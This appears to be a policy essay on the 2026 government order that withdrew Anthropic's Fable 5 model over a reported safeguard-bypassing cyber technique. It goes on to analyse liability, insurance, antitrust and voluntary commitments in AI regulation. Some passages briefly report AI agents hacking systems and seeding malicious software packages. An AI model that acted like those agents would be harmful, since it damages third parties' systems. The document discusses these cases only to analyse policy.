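The government gave its reasons mostly indirectly. Sacks, who had left office by then, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

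Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had presented only verbal evidence. It described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed as minor, already known, and discoverable with other public models. It argued that if every model with such a narrow weakness had to be withdrawn, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect. Its statement doesn't mention a request to fix or withdraw the model.

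Anthropic later tested the claim about other models, and according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. The report had also included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could reproduce it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders had made a similar point in an open letter. The available evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from the company itself, and the government disclosed no specific threat that outsiders could assess.

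It is also unclear how far officials acted out of hostility. In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, after the company sought limits on military use of its models. EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* reports that a court blocked the resulting sanctions with a preliminary injunction. When the June order came, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But retaliation alone doesn't explain why the government restored Fable 5 within three weeks, or why during those weeks it also got OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that even sound technical evidence should go through a structured process instead of a private argument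 between companies and officials, a criticism that applies whatever the motive was.

### Whether the law allowed it

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a single company a private letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had used these letters, known as "is informed" letters, to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, writes that the Fable order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

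He thought the legal basis was plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the letter's text and is more doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a listed group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce restricted foreign nationals from all countries and didn't say which military-intelligence uses it meant.

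The harder legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model itself, and BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. But BIS has said that merely being able to access a technology doesn't count as a release of it. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export law to foreign remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

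A company named Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

Frazier (2026), another Cato writer, judged the order in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* by four standards that apply to any use of state power. People should be able to know the rules that bind them, rules should be in place before officials enforce them, and officials should act only where they have clear authority and should treat like cases alike. The order did badly on all four. The public learned of it from Anthropic, hardly anyone in the industry had expected it, the authority for it was doubtful, and comparable models stayed on sale. Libertarians call this arbitrary power, and the government exercised it without a licensing agency.

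### Approval by negotiation

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick listed the terms in his letter lifting the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations would have access to Mythos 5. BIS often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it negotiated this agreement in private, so the next developer can't tell what the government will expect.

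Anthropic also trained a new safeguard, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The safeguard also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside them and a share of its computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but Anthropic was not well placed to refuse while its best product was off the market.

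Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). Four weeks earlier, the president had said that government approval was not required.

The shutdown also hurt allied governments. Several had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and they lost access along with everyone else. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". If foreign customers come to agree with him, American developers will lose more than 19 days of sales because of the order.

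### Holding models back

Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, and Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, condemned the order even though they had little sympathy for Anthropic's regulatory strategy. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes their warning that further unexplained use of export controls "will make companies slow-walk new models". They compared the threat to a sword hanging over every lab, with no indication of when or why it might fall.

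Suppose an order to withdraw a model would cost its developer $500 million, and delaying the launch for a month of extra checks would cost $50 million. The delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of an order by more than ten percentage points. If the government has published its criteria for such orders, the developer can work out which checks would do that. Otherwise it might spend the month on the wrong checks, so its safest course is to ask officials privately what they want.

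Unclear rules may produce informal licensing as well as delay. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 looks like an example of both. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day Mythos 5 received partial clearance, cites the two companies' experience as proof that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary licensing system. Two cases in a month are suggestive, but they don't show how often companies will postpone models on their own, and outsiders rarely learn when a company quietly delays a launch.

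### Public criteria, written findings, appeal and expiry

The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, published a list of reforms that would let the government act against a dangerous model but require it to explain its decision. The think tank wanted the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a released model, and then wanted Congress to put them into law. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a weakness must be to count as a national-security emergency rather than a bug to fix, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. The list also addresses evidence and time limits.

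| Proposed safeguard | What happened in June | Probable effect on the Fable case |
|---|---|---|
| Public criteria for restricting a model | The letter gave no specific details of the concern | Anthropic could have compared the weakness with a known threshold |
| A written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any order | Officials gave Anthropic verbal evidence | Officials would have struggled to write one, since Anthropic knew of no resulting harm |
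| Notice to four congressional committees within 48 hours | Company and officials negotiated in private | Committees would have had the evidence by 14 June |
| A right of appeal | Anthropic had to bargain with the department that had issued the order | Somebody else could have reviewed the decision |
| Expiry after 30 days without new evidence | Commerce lifted the order after 18 days | No shorter shutdown, but less power for officials to hold out for concessions |

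The requirement for a written finding might have done the most to prevent the order, but "broad, ongoing harm" is a poor test for catastrophic risk. If officials learned that a released model could give expert help with a pathogen, they would have to wait until people were falling ill to act. A better test would also cover strong evidence of grave and imminent harm. This test would give officials more discretion, which is a reason to keep the notice to Congress and the appeal.

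The expiry date may also be weaker than it looks. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. The Atlantic Council's version is stricter because renewal would require new evidence, but it would work only if somebody outside the executive branch could reject evidence that wasn't new.

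The list would also divide the work between agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, would examine the model, and BIS could act only on CAISI's written finding. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, so a rule like this might have stopped the order. But CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, is underfunded, and has no confirmed director. A secretary determined to restrict a model could pressure it. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to enforcement, so the council would not let the threshold for a review depend on what companies volunteer.

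The executive order's voluntary framework, due on 1 August, gave the administration an early chance to publish criteria. The administration produced a framework but kept it private. In a Cato Institute statement, Londoño complained that participation was by invitation and that evaluation results would stay unpublished. In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Because an administration can choose whether to limit its own discretion, lasting limits would have to come from Congress or the courts.

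### Ball's case for defining the state's role

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had argued before the order that people who distrust the state should want a law of this kind. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he describes himself as a classical liberal who opposes almost all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination and any pause in development. He makes an exception for catastrophic risks from people misusing AI, which he thinks are no longer just hypothetical because of cyberattacks.

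Three of his reasons are familiar: the scale of the harm, the state's duty to defend the country, and companies' weak incentives to prevent a disaster that would cost more than they own. His fourth reason, perhaps the most important to him, is a prediction about how governments behave:

1. Some models will be useful as weapons, both for the United States and against it.
2. The national-security agencies will not ignore them once they realise this.
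3. If nobody has defined the state's role by then, those agencies will try to control the technology and may keep the best of it for themselves and their chosen partners.
4. A law written beforehand could give the state a narrower role.
5. People who fear state power should therefore help to write that law.

Ball complains that most libertarians who share his fear have instead denied that catastrophic risks exist. He thinks this gains them a little time at best, and leaves other people to decide what the state may do. He proposes putting private institutions between the government and the developers.

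The June order is strong evidence for the second step. The administration rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in an executive order, then ten days later restricted a leading model over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. If officials who dislike regulation will do that, others probably will too. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) similarly concludes that a government without a legislative framework will resort to "ad hoc legal contortions".

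The third step has less support. Ball fears that the state will monopolise advanced AI, but the public regained access to Fable 5 in under three weeks. That may be weak evidence of how officials would treat a more dangerous model. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to be much less tolerant of powerful open models. The administration accepted Fable 5 because separate safety systems screened users' requests, and anyone who downloads an open model can train such safeguards away.

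Some critics would answer that the government acted because people in the industry kept warning it about AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", and Thierer agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls. Two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. His warnings may well have made officials quicker to act. But the Wall Street Journal traced the order to concerns Amazon's chief executive raised with the White House, and a model unusually good at finding security flaws would have interested intelligence agencies even if its maker had said nothing.

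### Whether a statute would restrain the state

Ball's fourth step, that a law can narrow what the state does, is the only step the June order doesn't test, because there was no frontier AI statute. A libertarian can fairly say that the trouble came from a broad export-control law already on the books, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and that Congress should narrow that law instead of passing a new one. Congress could, for example, declare that answering a user's question over the internet isn't an export.

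That change would have removed the likely basis for the June order without creating any power over AI. But officials who believed they faced a real emergency might then look for another legal authority. The Harvard Law Review essay finds that the sanctions powers in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be an even weaker basis for the order. Congress passed that act in 1977 partly to limit presidents' use of emergency economic powers, but presidents have since relied on it in dozens of emergencies. An amendment that bars controls on "informational materials" makes the act harder to use against AI, and this explicit ban has achieved more than the act's general purpose of restraint.

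The same distinction applies to a frontier AI law. A statute that creates a careful procedure for withdrawing a model, but doesn't address export controls, gives officials a second way to do what they can already attempt, and they would choose whichever was easier. To restrain them, the law would have to make its procedure the only one available against a released model and let a judge quickly suspend an order that bypassed it.

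A disclosure law alone would have done little to prevent the June order. Anthropic had worked with the American government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with the company. Officials still issued the order when they received a new report. Reporting duties may lead to better-informed decisions, but they don't limit what officials can do with the information.

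Several proposals would give the government more power. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It is unclear whether this power, or the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, would replace existing tools or add to them. Depending on its final wording, the House's remote-access bill could fix the legal weakness in the June order and make the next order harder to challenge.

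The libertarian objection treats the misuse of state power as a cost that a new law can only increase. In fact a law's effect on misuse is

*misuse the law makes possible − misuse the law prevents*

and the result can be negative. Suppose that without a statute there is a 30% chance each year of an arbitrary order against a leading model, and that a statute with an exclusive procedure would prevent half of these orders. The statute then reduces misuse as long as its own powers add less than 15 percentage points of new risk. If it leaves export controls untouched and so prevents only a tenth of the orders, it can add no more than three. The figures are invented, but they show why a sceptic might support one emergency power and oppose another that looks almost the same.

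Cato's writers have moved some way towards Ball's position. Londoño still thinks FDA-style approval is deeply flawed, but he wrote in July that the White House's informal system was in some ways worse, because a formal agency must at least give public reasons, hear appeals and stay within limits set by Congress. He asked Congress to pass a law limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulators. In October, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argued that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that restraining it is as urgent as restraining the companies. This argument is compatible with a first law on frontier AI if the law also binds the state.

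Such a law would be hard to pass because a president is more likely to sign a bill that gives him power than one that takes it away. Londoño (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI bill in the new Congress must survive a possible veto. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

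## Whether liability and insurance can replace rules

Libertarians who want neither a licensing agency nor a new emergency power can instead rely on the courts and the prospect of paying damages to keep companies careful. Abbott (2024), in *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that general criminal and civil law already applies in full to AI, so Congress doesn't yet need to create a comprehensive new regime. One of his examples is a Justice Department investigation into a scheme that allegedly used AI software to fix rents.

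Liability fits Hayek's argument about knowledge. A court judges one accident at a time, after it has happened, so nobody has to predict which dangers will matter. A mistaken verdict also usually affects fewer people than a mistaken regulation.

### What existing law covers

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that a company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused an injury the law recognises. Victims may also be able to sue over a defective product, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. According to *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026), Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, went through these options at a panel in October and said lawyers "aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company".

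Companies have had little success blaming the model. Air Canada told a tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer, and lost. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* stresses that the victim must still prove that the system caused the harm and the harm was foreseeable.

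Hacking law has a larger gap. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 sue. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that such laws are hard to apply to a company that did not know its agent was breaking into a computer. The victim can still sue for negligence, but courts have few settled standards for reasonable care in AI development. Strict liability would make a company pay for harm however careful it was, but Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), doubts that courts will impose it if they see AI as socially useful. He still expects negligence law to improve testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

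By August, OpenAI already faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* accepted that a chatbot app could be a product and let a product-liability claim proceed over the app's alleged contribution to a teenager's suicide. In such cases the victim and the product are both easy to identify, which may not be true after a catastrophe.

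### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), a working paper that a law journal published in 1984, the economist Steven Shavell works out when liability controls risk better than safety regulation. He compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to administer.

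Frontier developers know their own models better than any official does, which mostly favours liability over rules. A developer that expects to pay for accidents can pick the cheapest safeguard that works without having to convince a regulator. This knowledge advantage is smaller for weapons risks, because governments hold classified information about pathogens and foreign attackers. Neither developers nor governments know much about model abilities that nobody has discovered yet.

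Liability also tends to cost less to administer than regulation, since courts act only when somebody has suffered harm, while a regulator supervises careful companies too. Suppose legal costs are 30% of the damages. With a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, they average $3 million a year, probably less than a small agency would cost. But if the loss is $100 billion, they average $300 million a year. Regulating frontier developers is also unusually cheap because there are so few.

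The prospect of a lawsuit is less reliable. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has observed that victims of AI often struggle to prove, or even realise, that a system caused their loss. For example, hundreds of malicious packages hit the software registry RubyGems in May 2026, and independent researchers only later tied the attack to OpenAI's agents. LawAI told senators that existing law will do too little to deter criminal misuse. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is the obvious defendant but usually can't pay, and the developer can argue that the criminal alone is responsible.

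Courts may be able to find fault without seeing inside a model. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. But her reasoning works only if someone can identify the car or, in other cases, the model that caused the harm.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. A frontier developer creates both kinds of risk. Courts can deal with a chatbot that misstates a refund policy, but the risk from a model that could help someone make a pathogen is more like the risk from a chemical plant.

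### Using both

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better, and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, while the threat of damages weakens when injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

An invented example shows how the combination can work. A regulator can't tell which of two developers would cause $10 million of harm a year on average and which would cause $200 million. A basic safeguard costs $2 million and halves the harm, and a full one costs $20 million and eliminates it. Because many victims never sue, each developer expects to pay for only 30% of the harm it causes.

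| Policy | What the developers do | Yearly cost of safeguards and remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | The safer one does nothing, the riskier one installs the full safeguard | $30 million |
| Basic safeguard required, no liability | Both install the basic safeguard | $109 million |
| Full safeguard required, no liability | Both install the full safeguard | $40 million |
| Basic safeguard required, with liability | The safer one installs the basic safeguard, the riskier one the full safeguard | $27 million |

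The mild rule works poorly alone but is the best policy when combined with liability, which gives the riskier developer a reason to go beyond it. This result depends on how often victims recover their losses. If the developers expected to pay for more than 40% of the harm, the safer one would install the basic safeguard anyway, and the rule would add nothing. Libertarians who rely on the courts are in effect assuming that developers expect to pay for a large share of the harm.

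### A loss larger than the company

Liability can't compensate victims in full if their losses exceed what the company is worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell covers in his survey of accident liability. Dean Ball gives an example in his Hyperdimensional essay. Someone uses a model from Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Even if the victims took the whole company, they would recover only 16% of their losses.

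The developer's expected payment is

*p × s × the smaller of L and W*

where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *s* is the chance that victims sue and win, *L* is the loss, and *W* is the company's worth. Suppose a safeguard would cut *p* by one percentage point a year. In Ball's example, that saves society an expected $50 billion a year, but saves the company at most $8 billion. A company thinking only of its own losses would therefore reject a safeguard that cost $10 billion a year, even though the public benefit was five times as large. If victims had only an even chance of winning, it would reject anything over $4 billion.

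For smaller disasters, a high corporate value narrows the gap or closes it.

| Loss | Share uncovered if the developer is worth $800 billion | Share uncovered if the developer is worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0% | 0% |
| $100 billion | 0% | 90% |
| $1 trillion | 20% | 99% |
| $5 trillion | 84% | 99.8% |

SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion. A developer worth $800 billion could pay for a $100 billion disaster, so Ball's argument doesn't apply to the largest companies for much of what the law calls catastrophic risk. It applies much more strongly to small developers, which state laws exempt from most duties.

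Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt them if avoiding it costs money today. That goes too far, because the owners of an $800 billion company have $800 billion to lose. But they have no financial reason to stop a $1 trillion disaster from becoming a $5 trillion one.

Victims might also recover much less than 16%. Most of a developer's value is the profit investors expect it to make, and customers may leave after a disaster. If three-quarters of the value disappeared before a court ruled, the victims could collect $200 billion, or 4% of their losses. The owners would still lose everything, but the market would cause most of that loss, so liability would add less to their caution than the company's value before the disaster suggests.

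### What insurance can add

Insurance could enable a small developer to pay for the harm it causes. It could also turn the remote threat of liability into a yearly premium, and an insurer that charges less for better security rewards precautions long before any accident. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the developer's work, since its own money is at stake. If the insurer can't inspect that work, insurance may make the developer less careful, because someone else bears the loss.

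Pricing is the first obstacle. Car insurers can use records of millions of crashes, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. If an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $10 billion claim is between 0.1% and 1%, the fair premium is between $10 million and $100 million. Experts at the October panel added that the technology changes so quickly that last year's claims are a poor guide, and that different companies' systems may share the same vulnerabilities.

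Shared vulnerabilities undermine the way insurance normally works. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance each year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and rarely more than $200 million. If one shared flaw would trigger every claim at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average is the same, but the insurer needs roughly 50 times as much in reserve.

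Insurers have been cautious so far. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could start using in January 2026. A company whose general policy contains one may have no cover when its chatbot harms somebody. But in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling specialist policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. These policies cover ordinary business failures, so they are little evidence that anyone would insure a frontier developer against a catastrophe.

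The panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. It requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and it caps the industry's total liability. If five AI developers each promised $100 billion to a similar pool, the pool would cover 10% of the loss in Ball's example, and a shared flaw could hit all five at once. Compulsory insurance is also a form of ex ante regulation. If a developer can't legally train a model without a policy, an insurer that refuses to sell one has in effect denied it a licence.

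### Libertarians who distrust juries

Many libertarians who want AI left to existing law don't want Congress to make lawsuits easier. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposed a bill to let people sue over defective AI systems and warned that it would set back American AI and the economy. But Townhall's column against regulatory capture preferred liability to audits because liability would cost the largest developers more.

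Ball thinks existing law and private problem-solving will deal with most everyday harms from AI. But he also calls existing law "often terrible", and he especially dislikes judges and juries second-guessing how a company designed its algorithms, which is where he sees American tort law heading. A jury that finds a design unreasonable is making a safety rule, usually without technical training, and another jury may decide the opposite. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) similarly argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to manage AI risk consistently.

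Strict liability would avoid much of this problem, because a court would decide whether the model caused the harm, not whether a better design existed. But developers would then pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, which might discourage useful models along with dangerous ones. Libertarians therefore have to choose between a standard that lets juries judge design decisions and one that holds even careful companies liable.

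Courts can also impose rules in advance. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, and Dickinson Wright reports that the state wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If a judge agreed, OpenAI would face something close to licensing without any legislature having voted for it.

### Liability bills in Congress

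Congress had several liability proposals before it but had passed none by early December 2026. One is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general sue in federal court. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability. Someone claiming a defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, the kind of dispute Ball objects to. A business that merely used the system could often get itself dismissed from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction.

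The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. One large AI provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Such terms can worsen the judgment-proof problem by moving a loss from a company worth hundreds of billions to a customer worth far less.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, as long as the developers publish a model card and key design specifications. The protection, which PYMNTS describes as a safe harbour, would not cover recklessness. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls immunity in exchange for better governance the "carrot" and ordinary lawsuits the "stick". The "net" is a no-fault scheme that pays victims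 quickly without deciding who was to blame. It would help people who can't prove negligence, but it would deter carelessness only if riskier developers paid more into it.

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers with partial preemption of state AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that if a developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable", a victim would not have to prove that a better one existed.

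In early October, after the agent attacks of 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which targets hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would narrow the gap over intent in two ways. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an operator or developer (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

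Murphy says executives could go to prison, a threat that still works when the damage exceeds the company's worth. The developer's duty could also discourage testing, because a company that measures its agent's hacking ability creates evidence of what it knew. The phrase "reason to know" limits that temptation, but how far depends on what courts expect a developer to test. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the victims of a biological attack.

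On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A developer's contracts and reputation with its customers protect third parties least, so the draft directly addresses the externality.

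In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring lists both October proposals among those the next Congress may consider, but expects divided government to leave their scope and timing uncertain. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

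## Why voluntary commitments may not hold

The threat of damages keeps a developer careful only up to what the company is worth. People who want neither new rules nor bigger lawsuits therefore also rely on the developers' own promises. Voluntary commitments need no agency, and a company can revise them as fast as the technology changes. The argument against relying on them has four premises:

1. Competition rewards the less careful developer.
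2. Outsiders can't verify that a developer is keeping its promises.
3. A developer can withdraw a promise that becomes expensive.
4. The people at risk have no say in what developers promise.

Developers face competition, can act in secret and are free to withdraw from their commitments, so they will probably not keep them when doing so would put them at the greatest disadvantage. The public's lack of a say is a separate complaint that would apply even if every developer kept its word.

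### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or go fast. Being careful means spending extra months testing and securing a model before release. Higher numbers mean a better outcome for that developer.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A goes fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

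If developer B is careful, developer A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. A does better by going fast in either case, and so does B, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't change these payoffs, so each developer gains by breaking it even if both want a careful industry.

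Now suppose somebody verifies what the developers do and imposes a penalty of 2 for going fast. Going fast now yields 2 against a careful rival, less than the 3 from being careful, and −1 against a fast rival, less than the 0 from being careful. Both developers therefore choose to be careful and get 3 each, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would work, because going fast never gains a developer more than 1.

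The penalty's effect depends on verification. If an inspector catches only 30% of fast developers, a penalty of 2 becomes an expected penalty of 0.6, and both developers go fast again. For a penalty of 2 to deter them, the inspector has to catch more than half of fast developers.

Developers might manage without an inspector if they face the same choice with every new model. Each could stay careful as long as the other does, and go fast in every later round once the other cheats. Cheating then gains 1 in the current round but loses 2 in every later round. Staying careful pays off if a developer values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If cheating stays hidden for one extra round, that threshold rises to about 58%. This kind of cooperation also depends on being able to retaliate in later rounds, which may be impossible if AI that improves itself gives one developer a permanent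 lead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams and finds that more teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger. The danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A rule that made developers publish their models' capabilities but not their precautions might therefore speed up a race, while publishing the precautions could reassure rivals that they can be careful without falling behind.

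The payoffs above are invented, but people inside the industry describe similar pressure. Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from the company in February 2026, wrote that its staff constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". Both accounts come from one company, which claims to do more for safety than its competitors, so they show that the pressure exists but not how often developers give in to it.

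### Sacks's reply to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators, a joint slowdown and global cooperation. Anthropic could admit the evaluators on its own, but the other two steps need partners.

David Sacks replied on X the next day, in a post quoted at length by Townhall (2026). "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman, arguing that they could slow down without anyone's permission. He said their two companies have a duopoly on the most capable models and have claimed that their lead is widening. He added that slowing down would be good business, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge product-liability claims and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He would take it as a bid for regulatory capture if they made their preferred rules a condition of slowing down.

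Sacks is right that no law obliges a company to train or release a model. His point about customers also changes the payoffs in the game. If a careless developer already loses more than 1 through lawsuits and cancelled contracts, no further penalty is needed. Losses that large are most plausible for a fault that customers will notice, such as an agent that ignores instructions. They are less plausible for a weakness that helps a stranger attack somebody else, since the customer may never learn of it and the victim may be unable to trace it.

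His point about the lead is correct in some circumstances. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and careful testing takes two months longer than hasty testing. The developer can test carefully and still release its model four months before the rival. Hasty testing would gain it little and make an accident more likely. But if the developer tests carefully each time and the rival tests hastily, the lead shrinks to four months, then two, and is gone after three models. A lead therefore removes the dilemma only temporarily, unless the leader also improves faster than its rivals.

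The lead also has to be over every serious rival. Sacks describes two companies far ahead of everyone else, but neither is far ahead of the other. If either Anthropic or OpenAI slowed down alone, the other could take its customers. The table shows this situation. If five or six companies take turns in the lead, as the R Street Institute counts, it would be even harder for one of them to slow down alone.

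Both companies could slow down together, using their lead over the rest. If the best open models are about four months behind, as the Townhall column on capture estimated, a joint delay of three months would leave both companies ahead. Sacks himself doubts that China would join a global agreement, so the size of that lead limits how long a joint delay could last. The companies would also have to trust each other, and they would probably need an agreement.

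### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides alone to delay a model doesn't violate Section 1, even if a competitor then does the same for its own reasons.

An agreement is riskier because courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without asking whether it did any good. They might treat a joint limit on training or releases the same way. Safety is a weak defence for such a deal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take the matter to Congress.

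Developers can still do a good deal together:

- They can share safety research and information about attacks, and write common technical standards, if they don't use the meetings to fix prices or release dates.
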